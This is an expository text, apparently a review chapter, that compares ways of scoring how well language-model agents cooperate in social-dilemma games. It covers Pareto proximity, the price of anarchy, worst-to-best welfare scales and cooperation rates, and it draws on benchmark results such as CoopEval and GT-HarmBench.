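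Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, report a frontier measure that doesn't need an equilibrium. They train a language model to consider both its own welfare and the user's, and they score each answer on both. The answers that no other answer beats on both scores form the frontier. For each point on the frontier, they express an answer's shortfall on each score as a fraction of that score's observed range and keep the larger fraction. The smallest of these fractions is the answer's regret, and the model's result is the average regret over all answers. As with Pareto proximity, lower is better.

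This works when nobody can calculate the true optimum, but it measures answers only against other answers in the same comparison. On a set of writing tasks, the average regret of Zhu and colleagues' main model was 0.115 when compared with one rival and 0.216 when compared with another. The frontier and the observed ranges changed between the two comparisons, though the model's own answers presumably did not.

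A more basic problem is that exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma is Pareto-optimal, so it gets a perfect frontier score. The table compares this score with the other two, with the frontier distance rescaled so that mutual defection scores 1.

| Outcome | Distance to the frontier | Payoff-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One exploits the other | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
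| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Regret also fails to distinguish mutual cooperation from exploitation. If the four outcomes of this game were the answers being compared, mutual cooperation and exploitation would both have a regret of 0, while mutual defection would have a regret of 0.4.

One possible repair is to count only the part of the frontier where every player gets at least their equilibrium payoff. This excludes exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the victim gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get from mutual defection. This restriction doesn't help much in the common-pool game. If three players take 10 tokens each and the other seven take none, each taker gets 31 points and each of the others gets 21. This is still a Pareto optimum, since any other outcome would leave someone worse off, and everyone gets more than the equilibrium payoff of 10. The group would therefore get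 a perfect frontier score, although it has lost 60 of the 300 points available and its payoff-based score is 0.3.

The Pareto frontier is the better reference for judging whether a group missed a chance to make some players better off without making any worse off, particularly when the players' payoffs are in different units. Measuring how much the group achieved together requires a scale with a single optimum.

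Even a single optimum must be recalculated whenever the rules change. Kumar and colleagues ran O-Ring with subgroups of three, five and eight players. If the pool, the threshold and the total reward stay the same, the best withdrawal per player is 4 units in subgroups of three, 6 in subgroups of five and almost 8 in subgroups of eight. Withdrawing 6 units is therefore optimal in one version, wasteful in another and part of a failed project in the third.

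### When the scale breaks down

If the two anchors have the same value, the score requires dividing by zero. This happens in zero-sum games and in games where self-interest already leads to the best outcome, but it can also result from which equilibria a researcher uses. In the Battle of the Sexes, both pure equilibria give the pair 3 points in total, which is the maximum, so using either one makes the anchors equal. The mixed equilibrium gives them only 1.33, because the players choose the same option just four times in nine. With the mixed equilibrium as the upper anchor, the score is defined, and a pair that never matches scores 1.8.

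Anchors that are close together but not equal are more dangerous than equal ones, because the formula still produces a number. In Collective Risk, at the usual 50% risk, the scale runs from 500 points for giving nothing to 900 for reaching the threshold exactly, a gap of 400. At a 12% risk, a group that gives nothing can expect to keep 880 of its 1,000 points, so the gap is only 20. At 10%, the two ends meet, and below that giving nothing is both the only equilibrium and the social optimum.

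Suppose a model always gives nothing, so its true payoff-based score is 1, and a researcher runs 50 simulations. At a 50% risk, the standard error of the score is about 0.18. At a 12% risk, it is about 2.3, so a result of −1 or 3 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at that risk would take about 26,400 simulations.

Using expected payoffs removes this noise but doesn't make the scale less sensitive to small mistakes. A group that gives 110 tokens instead of 100 wastes 10 points, which adds 0.025 to its score at a 50% risk and 0.5 at a 12% risk. The near miss, in which nine players give their share and one gives nothing, scores 1.11 at a 50% risk and 4.96 at a 12% risk.

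A score like that can also distort an average over several games. A model that scores 0.5 in five games and 4.96 in a sixth averages 1.24, which looks worse than equilibrium play even though the model beat the equilibrium in five of the six games. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum gap between the anchors before the experiment and reporting the shortfall in points for any game with a smaller gap.

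## How does it compare with raw payoffs, shares of the maximum and cooperation rates?

To use Pareto proximity, researchers have to solve the game, choose an equilibrium and an optimum, and check that the two are far enough apart. Simpler measures avoid some or all of this work. Researchers can report the points that the agents earned, divide them by the most the group could have earned, place them between the worst and best possible totals, or count how often the agents cooperated. These measures usually rank groups in the same order in simple games, but in other games a group can score very well on one measure and very badly on another.

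### Raw payoffs

Within a single game, the total payoff and the payoff-based score rank groups identically, because the score is the total rescaled and reversed so that lower is better. The total also has units, so if a point is worth a dollar, "the group lost $140" is more informative than a score of 0.7.

Totals are much less useful for comparing games. Suppose ten agents finish with 160 points in one of the games that Kumar and colleagues used. In the common-pool game, their score is 0.70. In Public Goods, where they would have earned 100 by keeping everything and 200 at best, it is 0.40. In Collective Risk, it is 1.85, because they could have expected 500 points by giving nothing. In O-Ring, they can't earn 160, because the best possible total is 140.

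Averaging the totals from several games doesn't solve the problem, because the average would mostly reflect Collective Risk. The equilibrium and the optimum are 400 points apart in that game and 100 in Weakest-Link, so closing a tenth of the gap adds 40 points in Collective Risk and 10 in Weakest-Link.

Individual payoffs can be even more misleading, because an agent can do well at the others' expense. In the common-pool game, a ranking by individual payoff would put a lone taker first, although taking 10 tokens lowers the group's total by 20 points. If every agent did the same, each would get 10 points instead of the 30 they could have had.

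### Shares of the maximum

Dividing the group's total by the best possible total puts different games on a similar scale. The 160 points are 53% of the maximum in the common-pool game, 80% in Public Goods and 18% in Collective Risk. But these percentages don't show how much the group would have earned without cooperation. Purely selfish players get 33% of the maximum in the common-pool game and 56% in Collective Risk, so a group that gets 50% does better than selfish players in the first game and worse in the second.

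*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) reports a share of the maximum. In its simulation, 225 copies of a language model chose where to live among nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50. A resident's satisfaction is 1 when their neighbourhood is exactly half full, and it falls towards 0 as the neighbourhood empties and to 0.5 as it fills up. The best total is therefore 225, with 25 residents in each neighbourhood. The prompt asked the agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total, and the simulation ended once at least 90% of them had stayed put for three steps in a row.

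Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models reached the maximum. Two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o3-mini, both finished with about 86% of it. By our calculation, the expected share would have been higher, at about 90%, if every resident had picked a neighbourhood at random. When the agents could also post on a public message board, o1-mini's share rose to 93%, while o3-mini's stayed at 86%.

An equilibrium gives a second point of comparison. Suppose five neighbourhoods have 45 residents each and the other four are empty. Everyone's satisfaction is 0.6, and nobody wants to move, because a resident would get 0.58 in another crowded neighbourhood and 0.04 in an empty one. This is the worst pure equilibrium, and it gives 60% of the maximum. With it as the upper anchor, the payoff-based Pareto proximity is 0.36 for o1-mini without the message board and about 0.26 for random choice. o1-mini's score shows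 that the group beat the worst equilibrium, but readers still need the random baseline to see that it did worse than chance.

Li and colleagues point out that their ratio can also hide an uneven distribution of residents, so they report a Gini index too. This standard measure of inequality is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same number of residents. It was 0.22 for o1-mini without the message board.

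### The price of anarchy

Li and colleagues call their ratio the "Price of Anarchy", but the term usually means the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Some authors invert the fraction. If the players are minimising costs, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits the term to a 1999 paper by the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. The price of anarchy depends only on the game, so it stays the same however the agents play. In the neighbourhood game it is 225/135, or 1.67, for every model.

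In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation totals 6 points and mutual defection totals 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. If *s* is the group's share of the maximum and *P* is the price of anarchy, payoff-based Pareto proximity with the worst equilibrium as its upper anchor is

(1 − *s*) / (1 − 1/*P*).

The numerator is the share of the maximum that the group lost, and the denominator is the share it would have lost at the equilibrium. In the common-pool game, *P* is 3, so a group at the equilibrium loses 67% of the maximum. A group with 160 of the 300 points has lost 47%, so the fraction is 0.7.

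Adding 10 points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma gives no player a reason to act differently, because defecting still earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector. But the best total rises from 6 to 26 and the equilibrium total from 2 to 22, so the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 1.18. When one agent exploits the other, the pair's share of the maximum rises from 83% (5 of 6 points) to 96% (25 of 26).

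Pareto proximity stays the same, and the proof is short. Let *W* be the group's total, *O* the total at the optimum and *E* the total at the equilibrium, so that the score is (*O* − *W*) / (*O* − *E*). Suppose each player receives a fixed bonus whatever happens, and the bonuses add up to *K*. A fixed bonus doesn't change which action is best for a player or which outcome has the highest total, so both anchors are still the same outcomes. The new score is

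((*O* + *K*) − (*W* + *K*)) / ((*O* + *K*) − (*E* + *K*)),

and *K* cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. If we instead multiply every player's payoffs by the same positive number *c*, the score becomes *c*(*O* − *W*) / *c*(*O* − *E*), and *c* cancels. In the example, the exploitative pair scores (6 − 5) / (6 − 2) before the change and (26 − 25) / (26 − 22) after it, which is 0.25 both times.

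The choice of zero point matters in real experiments. In both Weakest-Link and O-Ring, the worst equilibrium total is 0, so calculating the price of anarchy would mean dividing by zero. In Collective Risk, the price of anarchy depends on whether we count what players keep or what they lose from the 1,000 tokens they receive. They keep 900 at the optimum and 500 at the equilibrium, which gives a ratio of 1.8. They lose 100 at the optimum and 500 at the equilibrium, which gives a ratio of 5. Pareto proximity is the same either way.

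### How far can the ratio move?

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that this sensitivity has no limit in congestion games, which researchers often analyse with the price of anarchy. In these games, players choose among shared resources, such as roads or machines, that become more costly as more players use them. A well-known theorem states that if resources cost *ax* + *b* when *x* players use them, and neither *a* nor *b* is negative, the worst equilibrium costs at most 2.5 times as much as the optimum.

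Piliouras and colleagues give a realistic example of a resource that violates the condition on *b*. A machine takes 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it needs a second to reset. They write its cost as 2*x* − 1. This is positive whenever anyone uses the machine, but *b* is −1, so the theorem doesn't apply. They prove that if such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players who have two strategies each.

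One of their examples has the following costs, where *w* is any number above 1 and lower is better.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | *w* + 1, *w* + 1 | *w*, *w* |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1, 1 | *w* + 1, *w* + 1 |

Both outcomes in which the players choose differently are equilibria, since switching alone raises a player's cost to *w* + 1. Each player's cost is 1 in one equilibrium and *w* in the other, so the price of anarchy is *w*, which can be arbitrarily large.

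Subtracting a constant has the same effect. If *w* is 2, the price of anarchy is 2. If we take 0.99 off every cost, the two equilibria cost each player 0.01 and 1.01, and the price of anarchy rises to 101. With the worse equilibrium as the upper anchor, Pareto proximity is 0 at one equilibrium and 1 at the other, both before and after the subtraction.

Averaging over the equilibria, with more weight on those that learning agents reach more often, doesn't always prevent such extremes. Piliouras and colleagues tested this idea. In the game above, agents that start from random strategies and learn by a standard rule have an expected cost of at most twice the optimum, however large *w* is. But shifting the costs can again make the average ratio as large as we like, although it doesn't change how the agents learn.

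The ratio still has a clear meaning when the quantities it compares are exact measurements, as Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge. Travel time, for example, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one journey takes twice as long as another. Pareto proximity discards this information. Equilibrium play scores 1 whether selfishness loses the group 1% of its maximum or 67%, so a company deciding whether to pay for better coordination would need the ratio or the gap in dollars.

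Other researchers have tried to fix the ratio. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, measures how much each player gains relative to a reference point, then divides the best total gain by the total gain in the worst equilibrium. If we used each player's lowest possible payoff as the reference point in the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio would be 3 with or without the extra 10 points. However, the researcher has to choose the reference point, and a different one would give a different ratio. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) proposes a version that, unlike Pareto proximity, also stays the same when only one player's payoffs are rescaled.

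### A change that Pareto proximity does not survive

Other changes besides fixed bonuses also leave incentives alone. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent now has to process any help it receives, so we subtract 4 points from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

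A still gains 2 points by defecting if B cooperates, and 1 point if B defects. The subtraction depends only on the other player's move, so a player can't avoid it by acting differently. Piliouras and colleagues call such games "strategically equivalent" and note that an observer could not tell from the players' behaviour which game they were playing.

But the totals are now −2 for mutual cooperation, 1 if only one player defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Mutual defection is now both the social optimum and the only equilibrium, so the two ends of the scale are the same and Pareto proximity is undefined. With a smaller processing cost of 2 points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both total 2, and the optimum is a total of 3, reached when only one player defects. A pair that always cooperates then goes from a perfect 0 to a score of 1 without changing its behaviour.

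This is not a flaw in the score, because cooperation does less good in the new games and a measure of how well the group did should reflect that. But the example shows that incentives alone can't determine such a measure, which must also account for effects on other players that a selfish player would ignore. If a researcher gets those effects wrong, the score will be wrong even when the equilibrium is right.

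### Scaling from the worst outcome to the best

Another option is a scale that runs from the lowest possible total to the highest. The same proof shows that adding a fixed bonus or multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number doesn't change the result. This scale doesn't require finding an equilibrium, and the result is always between 0 and 1. It also works in the rice and cassava game, where Pareto proximity is undefined, and can show that the farmers planted the wrong crops.

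Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this scale in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* for groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. They call the score "welfare efficiency", and higher is better. Querying a language model for every move would have been expensive in groups this large, so they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. The prompt asked for either a "Collective" strategy, which puts the group first, or a "Selfish" one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 Collective and 512 Selfish strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in all.

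Each game lasts 20 rounds, and in each round a player either cooperates or defects:

- **Public goods:** a cooperator gives up 1 point, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players.
- **Threshold game:** a cooperator gives up 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the players cooperate.
- **Resource game:** players harvest from a shared stock that regrows, and a defector harvests twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone defects in the first round, the stock is gone for good.

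Willis and colleagues first mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in different proportions, drawing 200 groups for each mixture. Welfare fell as the share of Selfish strategies grew, but the pattern varied by model. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was Selfish, while groups of mostly Selfish GPT strategies came close to the lowest possible total. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture with four players, but with 64 players even a fully Collective group reached only 50%. Claude's and GPT's fully Collective groups did well at every group size.

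They then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and attitude. Each user's agent played in groups of 4 or 64, and the user compared the agent's payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer's agent. The more the peer's agent had earned by comparison, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's choice. After 2,000 generations with groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users had Selfish agents, depending on the game. Most of the available welfare was lost, which is the danger of judging agents by their individual payoffs.

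The table shows welfare efficiency over the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs. In the last column, we convert this to payoff-based Pareto proximity, using everyone defecting as the upper anchor.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Pareto proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 0.35 |
| Threshold game | 4 | 57% | 0.50 |
| Resource game | 4 | 91% | 0.09 |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 0.96 |
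| Threshold game | 64 | 23% | 1.02 |
| Resource game | 64 | 15% | 0.85 |

In the public goods and resource games, the worst outcome is for everyone to defect, which is also an equilibrium. Pareto proximity is therefore 1 minus the welfare efficiency. In the threshold game with 64 players, by contrast, the total is lowest when exactly 31 cooperate, because they all contribute and the group still misses the threshold by one cooperator. The group then earns 33 points per round, compared with 64 if nobody cooperates and 160 at best. Universal defection therefore has a welfare efficiency of 24%.

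The worst-to-best scale doesn't show whether a group gained anything by cooperating, because it leaves out the equilibrium. Of the three games, groups of 64 score highest in the threshold game, at 23%, but they would have earned slightly more if every agent had defected in every round. In the public goods game they score only 4%, which is still slightly better than universal defection.

The position of the equilibrium can vary a lot between games. In Kumar and colleagues' Weakest-Link game, totals range from −90 to 100. If everyone chooses 0, making no effort, the total is 0, and the group would score 47% on that range.

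A worst-to-best scale also depends on outcomes that may never happen. If a game's designers add an action that destroys everyone's points, the lowest possible total falls and existing groups score higher, even if no agent ever uses the action. Pareto proximity has this problem only if the action, like the quit button, creates an equilibrium that the researcher uses as an anchor.

### Cooperation rates

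A cooperation rate is the easiest of these measures to calculate, because a researcher only has to decide which moves are cooperative and count them. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, it gives the same information as the more complicated measures, because each cooperative move adds 1 point to the group's total whatever the others do. A group in which 30% of moves are cooperative has a welfare efficiency of 30% and a Pareto proximity of 0.7.

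The cooperation rate is misleading when more cooperation isn't always better. In Kumar and colleagues' Collective Risk game, the group needs only 100 tokens over ten rounds. If everyone gives 9 of their 10 tokens in every round, the group passes the threshold in the second round and then gives away another 720 tokens with no benefit. Giving 90% of its tokens looks very cooperative, but the group finishes with only 100 points, fewer than if nobody had given anything. Its payoff-based score is (900 − 100) / (900 − 500), or 2.0.

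Some models play like this. Kumar and colleagues report contributions of 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round for small models such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B, even though the prompt shows the running total in each round. If all ten players gave these amounts, the payoff-based score would be between 1.9 and 2.2. The action-based score would be around 8 or 9 if distance counts equally in both directions, because the optimal contribution is 1 token per round.

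The same small models chose an effort of 9.9 to 10 in Weakest-Link and took 9.5 to 10 tokens in the common-pool game. A cooperation rate would make them look greedy in the common-pool game and generous in the other two. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models don't distinguish between the games and fall back on extreme strategies. A tendency to pick high numbers would explain all three results, even if the models had no disposition to cooperate or exploit.

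The threshold game is an even clearer case, because its best outcome has exactly half of the players cooperating. With 64 players, the total payoff is highest when 32 (50%) cooperate in every round and lowest when 31 (48%) do. If all 64 cooperate, 32 of them give up a point without benefiting anyone, and Pareto proximity is 0.33. Willis and colleagues found that the models' Collective strategies cooperated too much in this game. Groups usually did best when only about half of their strategies were Collective.

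An average rate also doesn't show when players cooperate. If all 64 players cooperate in half of the rounds and nobody does in the other half, the rate is again 50%. The group earns 128 points in a round when everyone cooperates and 64 when nobody does, for an average of 96 and a Pareto proximity of 0.67.

Despite these problems, cooperation rates are useful. Calculating them requires neither an equilibrium nor an optimum, so they work in games that nobody has solved. They also directly record how agents behaved, which can't always be inferred from a payoff. A low total in the threshold game could mean that almost nobody cooperated or that 31 of 64 players did, and a developer would want to fix these problems differently.

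Cooperation rates are most informative when researchers break them down by situation. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. They recorded how often it cooperated after each of the 5,461 possible histories of how many opponents had cooperated. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies were closest on average to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had done so in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to cooperating if at least one had. This difference would help a developer predict how the strategies will behave with new partners, and a single group's score would not show it.

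### Counting the best choices

A researcher can avoid the problem of too much cooperation by counting how often agents reach the social optimum, whatever actions that requires. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *GT-HarmBench* for 15 language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. They had GPT-5.1 take the risks that involve several parties from a public catalogue of AI risks and turn them into stories, each with the structure of one of six standard two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice.

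Each model played both sides of each scenario once. The main measure, "utilitarian accuracy", is the share of scenarios in which the two choices produced the highest total payoff. The average was 61%, and individual models ranged from 33% (Qwen3 30B) to 87% (Claude Opus 4.5). By game, the averages ranged from 47% in the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes to 100% in games with no conflict of interest.

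Like shares of the maximum, these percentages need to be compared with a baseline. The models' two results of 47% are much better than chance in the prisoner's dilemma but slightly worse than chance in the Battle of the Sexes. Players who chose at random would succeed 25% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where only one of the four outcomes counts as correct, and 50% of the time in the Battle of the Sexes, where both outcomes in which the players match are correct.

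Counting also treats all failures alike. This matters most in Chicken, where each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, but both do terribly if neither gives way. Cobben and colleagues found that binding contracts, one of several kinds of agreement they tested, raised accuracy by 3 percentage points across all the games. But in Chicken, models that expected the other side to give way often held firm, and the share of scenarios ending in a mutual crash rose from 6% to 38%. A payoff-based measure would give these crashes more weight than less harmful failures.

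Counting the best choices, however, doesn't require accurate payoffs. GPT-5.1 made up the numbers in these scenarios, and there is little reason to trust that a payoff of −8 is exactly twice as bad as one of −4. According to Cobben and colleagues, the ranking of the outcomes is enough to identify the best one in every game except Chicken, where the exact numbers matter. Pareto proximity depends on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs in every game, so it would turn these guesses into precise-looking scores. It would also fail in many of the Chicken scenarios because the total is the same when one player gives way as when both do. An equilibrium in which one player gives way is then already a social optimum, so the two anchors are equal.

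Researchers who use payoffs also have to decide whether to show them to the agents. When Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to the stories, accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and equilibrium play rose by 7.7. When the models saw only the payoffs, they chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Researchers can calculate Pareto proximity without showing the agents the payoffs, but Kumar and colleagues put them in the prompt, which may have made some of their models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic task.

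### One outcome on every scale

The table gives scores for one outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, in which A defects and B cooperates. The columns are the original game and the two altered versions, all with the same incentives.

| Measure | Original game | 10 added to every payoff | 4 subtracted when the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of A and B | 5, 0 | 15, 10 | 1, 0 |
| Total payoff | 5 | 25 | 1 |
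| Share of the maximum | 83% | 96% | 50% |
| Price of anarchy (of the game) | 3 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Worst-to-best scale | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Cooperation rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best outcome reached | No | No | No |
| Payoff-based Pareto proximity | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undefined |
| Action-based Pareto proximity | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undefined |

The worst-to-best result is 75% in all three games. The pair misses the best total because A defects in the first two games and because B cooperates in the third.

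## What have language models scored, and does the score predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 89,475 simulations of their six games, varying prompts and group sizes. They then used a regression to estimate how Pareto proximity depends on the model, the prompt and the game. An earlier version of their paper did the same with 35 models and 87,475 simulations, so we can see which results held up when they added models. Negative numbers mean a lower, better score.

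| Change | Effect in the earlier version (95% interval) | Effect in the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | −0.051 (−0.053 to −0.050) | −0.058 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | −0.038 (−0.043 to −0.033) | −0.035 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 0.000 (−0.005 to 0.005) | No credible effect |
| "Thinking" variant of a model | +0.029 (0.024 to 0.034) | No credible effect |

A theory-of-mind prompt asks the agent to consider what the other players are thinking. A chain-of-thought prompt asks it to reason step by step, and a thinking variant does so without being asked. An effect is "credible" if its 95% interval excludes zero. (The text of the latest version still gives the effect of size as 0.051, which seems to be left over from the earlier one.)

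These effects are small. Going from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, about two tenfold steps, lowers the expected score by 0.12. The choice of game matters far more than size, though Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor. The next table gives our own estimates of the score of a typical model with 10 billion parameters, using the earlier version's coefficients and assuming that the regression counts parameters in billions.

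| Game | Estimated score | Results within 20% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | 0.26 | 64% |
| O-Ring | 0.47 | Not given |
| Public Goods | 0.64 | Not given |
| Common-pool | 0.74 | Under 1% |
| Common-pool with punishment | 0.79 | 3% |
| Collective Risk | 0.80 | 17% |

The percentages in the last column are probably shares of simulations, though Kumar and colleagues don't say. They can't be shares of the 41 models, since 26 models would be 63% and 27 would be 66%.

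The option to punish didn't help the models on average. Kumar and colleagues note that it reduces extraction by 30% to 60% in experiments with people, but the models' score was about 0.05 higher with punishment than without it.

### What the average hides

The score for Collective Risk is hard to interpret. Without a cap, the small models that gave away almost all their tokens would score far above 1. But scores that high don't fit the regression, which puts the average for this game near 0.8 with a typical error of only 0.23, so Kumar and colleagues seem to have capped the score at 1. If so, a model that gives away almost everything gets the same score as one that gives nothing.

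The effect of size also combines opposite patterns. In the common-pool game, the same small models scored about 1, while larger ones such as Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 took 4.1 to 5.3 tokens and scored about 0.5. In Weakest-Link, the small models did better because their average effort was closer to the maximum. The regression estimates one size effect for all six games, so these differences partly cancel out. The larger models adjusted more to the game they were in, which is probably more useful to know than the estimated drop of 0.058.

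Model families differed too. In the earlier version, the two OLMo models scored 0.13 lower than expected from their size and the other factors, while the Nemotron and GPT-OSS models scored 0.05 higher. The 0.18 gap between OLMo and Nemotron is about three times the effect of a tenfold increase in size. The regression can't show which part of OLMo's training is responsible.

### How much the rules matter

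In the games above, every player was a copy of the same model. In their CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models and changed the rules they played under. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who multiplies it and decides whether to share the proceeds.

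Tewolde and colleagues instructed the model in every prompt to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral names such as "A0" so that a model could not recognise a famous game by its labels. They ran each combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

They compared the unmodified games with the four mechanisms their theorem covers: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Reputation came in two versions. The simpler one shows only what a new partner did before, and the richer one also shows how that partner's former partners behaved.

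The first column of results below uses their scale, on which 1 is universal cooperation. The second column reverses it to match Pareto proximity.

| Rules | Average payoff (higher is better) | As Pareto proximity (lower is better) | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.93 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, richer version | 0.227 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.321 | 0.68 | Not tested |
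| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.41 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.31 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.20 | 0.999 |

The same six models score anywhere from 0.93 to 0.20 depending on the rules. A Pareto proximity score therefore describes a model in a particular setting and is not a fixed trait of the model.

The scores for repetition vary widely between games, which the average doesn't show. When the results are rescaled for each game separately, repetition scores 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. The scores for contracts vary less, from 0.71 to 0.88.

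With contracts and mediation, one good proposal can be enough for the whole group. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted, and the group used the winner, so weaker models could accept a good contract without having to design one. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good for an agent as defecting, whatever the others did.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that a mechanism works better when agents can easily see what it changes. A contract states the new incentives outright, but under reputation an agent sees its partner's history and has to work out what that history predicts. Some of the behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so agents had no reason to build a good reputation.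 The extra information in the richer version of reputation made the results worse.

Tewolde also warns that the results compare particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. For example, the agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour, and a reputation system with a shared norm might do better.

The ranking also changes outside social dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues separately tested a Stag Hunt, in which the best outcome gives each player 5 points and is already an equilibrium. The two reputation systems scored highest, averaging 4.96 and 4.89, followed by repetition (4.79) and mediation (4.71). Contracts scored lowest of the mechanisms at 4.33, but still above the 3.67 scored without any mechanism. The weaker models may have found the contracts confusing in a game where they mostly needed to trust each other.

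### How a model can score more than 1

With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.138, although 1 is supposed to represent full cooperation. Subtracting that payoff from 1 would give a Pareto proximity of −0.14, which would mean the group did better than the optimum.

The rescaled payoff can exceed 1 because it measures one agent's own payoff, and contracts move points between agents. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates. Gemini averaged 1.642 points, so its rescaled payoff was (1.642 − 1) / (1.5 − 1), or 1.28. Its rescaled payoff was 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.11 in the traveller's dilemma and 1.16 in the trust game, and the mean of the four is 1.138.

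The payments add up to zero, so the excess came from other players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.846 points, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected. That average is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.62, but it shows that Claude can be one of the players making those payments. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

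An agent can also exceed 1 without payments, by exploiting a cooperator. In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 points and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the defector's rescaled payoff is 2. A group's average can't exceed 1 in these four games, because universal cooperation gives the highest possible total. So only the averages over all six models, not the scores of individual models, can be read as Pareto proximity in reverse.

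### What happens when users switch to the best-paid models

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of selection. All six models started with equal shares of a population, and over 1,000 steps the models that earned more increased their share. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, and the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average payoff rose to almost exactly 1.

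Willis and colleagues found that copying the highest-earning agents destroyed most of the welfare in groups of 64. The two results are compatible because copying spreads whatever behavior earns the most. Under a good contract, defectors earn less than cooperators, so users abandon them. In a large group without such a contract, defectors earn more.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

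Tewolde summarises two 2025 studies of models that reason at length before answering. Li and Shirado found that models optimised for reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games. One might expect the opposite, since these models can think through what happens if everyone is selfish.

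One possible reason is that reasoning helps a model identify defecting as the dominant action. A model that answers at once may instead default to being helpful.

CoopEval's results make reasoning look less important. In games played once, all the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash give the clearest comparison, because one had to answer without any explanation and still defected. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

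So the difference may be between older and newer models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which would pass on the same tendencies. In a summary for general readers, they write that "smarter AI models tend to behave more selfishly". This fits their results if "smarter" means newer, but not if it means reasoning before answering.

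Their prompt told each model to maximise its own points, so we can't infer from these experiments how the models would behave without that instruction. Given the prompt, a model that defected in a one-shot dilemma was following instructions, and GPT-4o's cooperation was partly a mistake. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes recognised the dominant action but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

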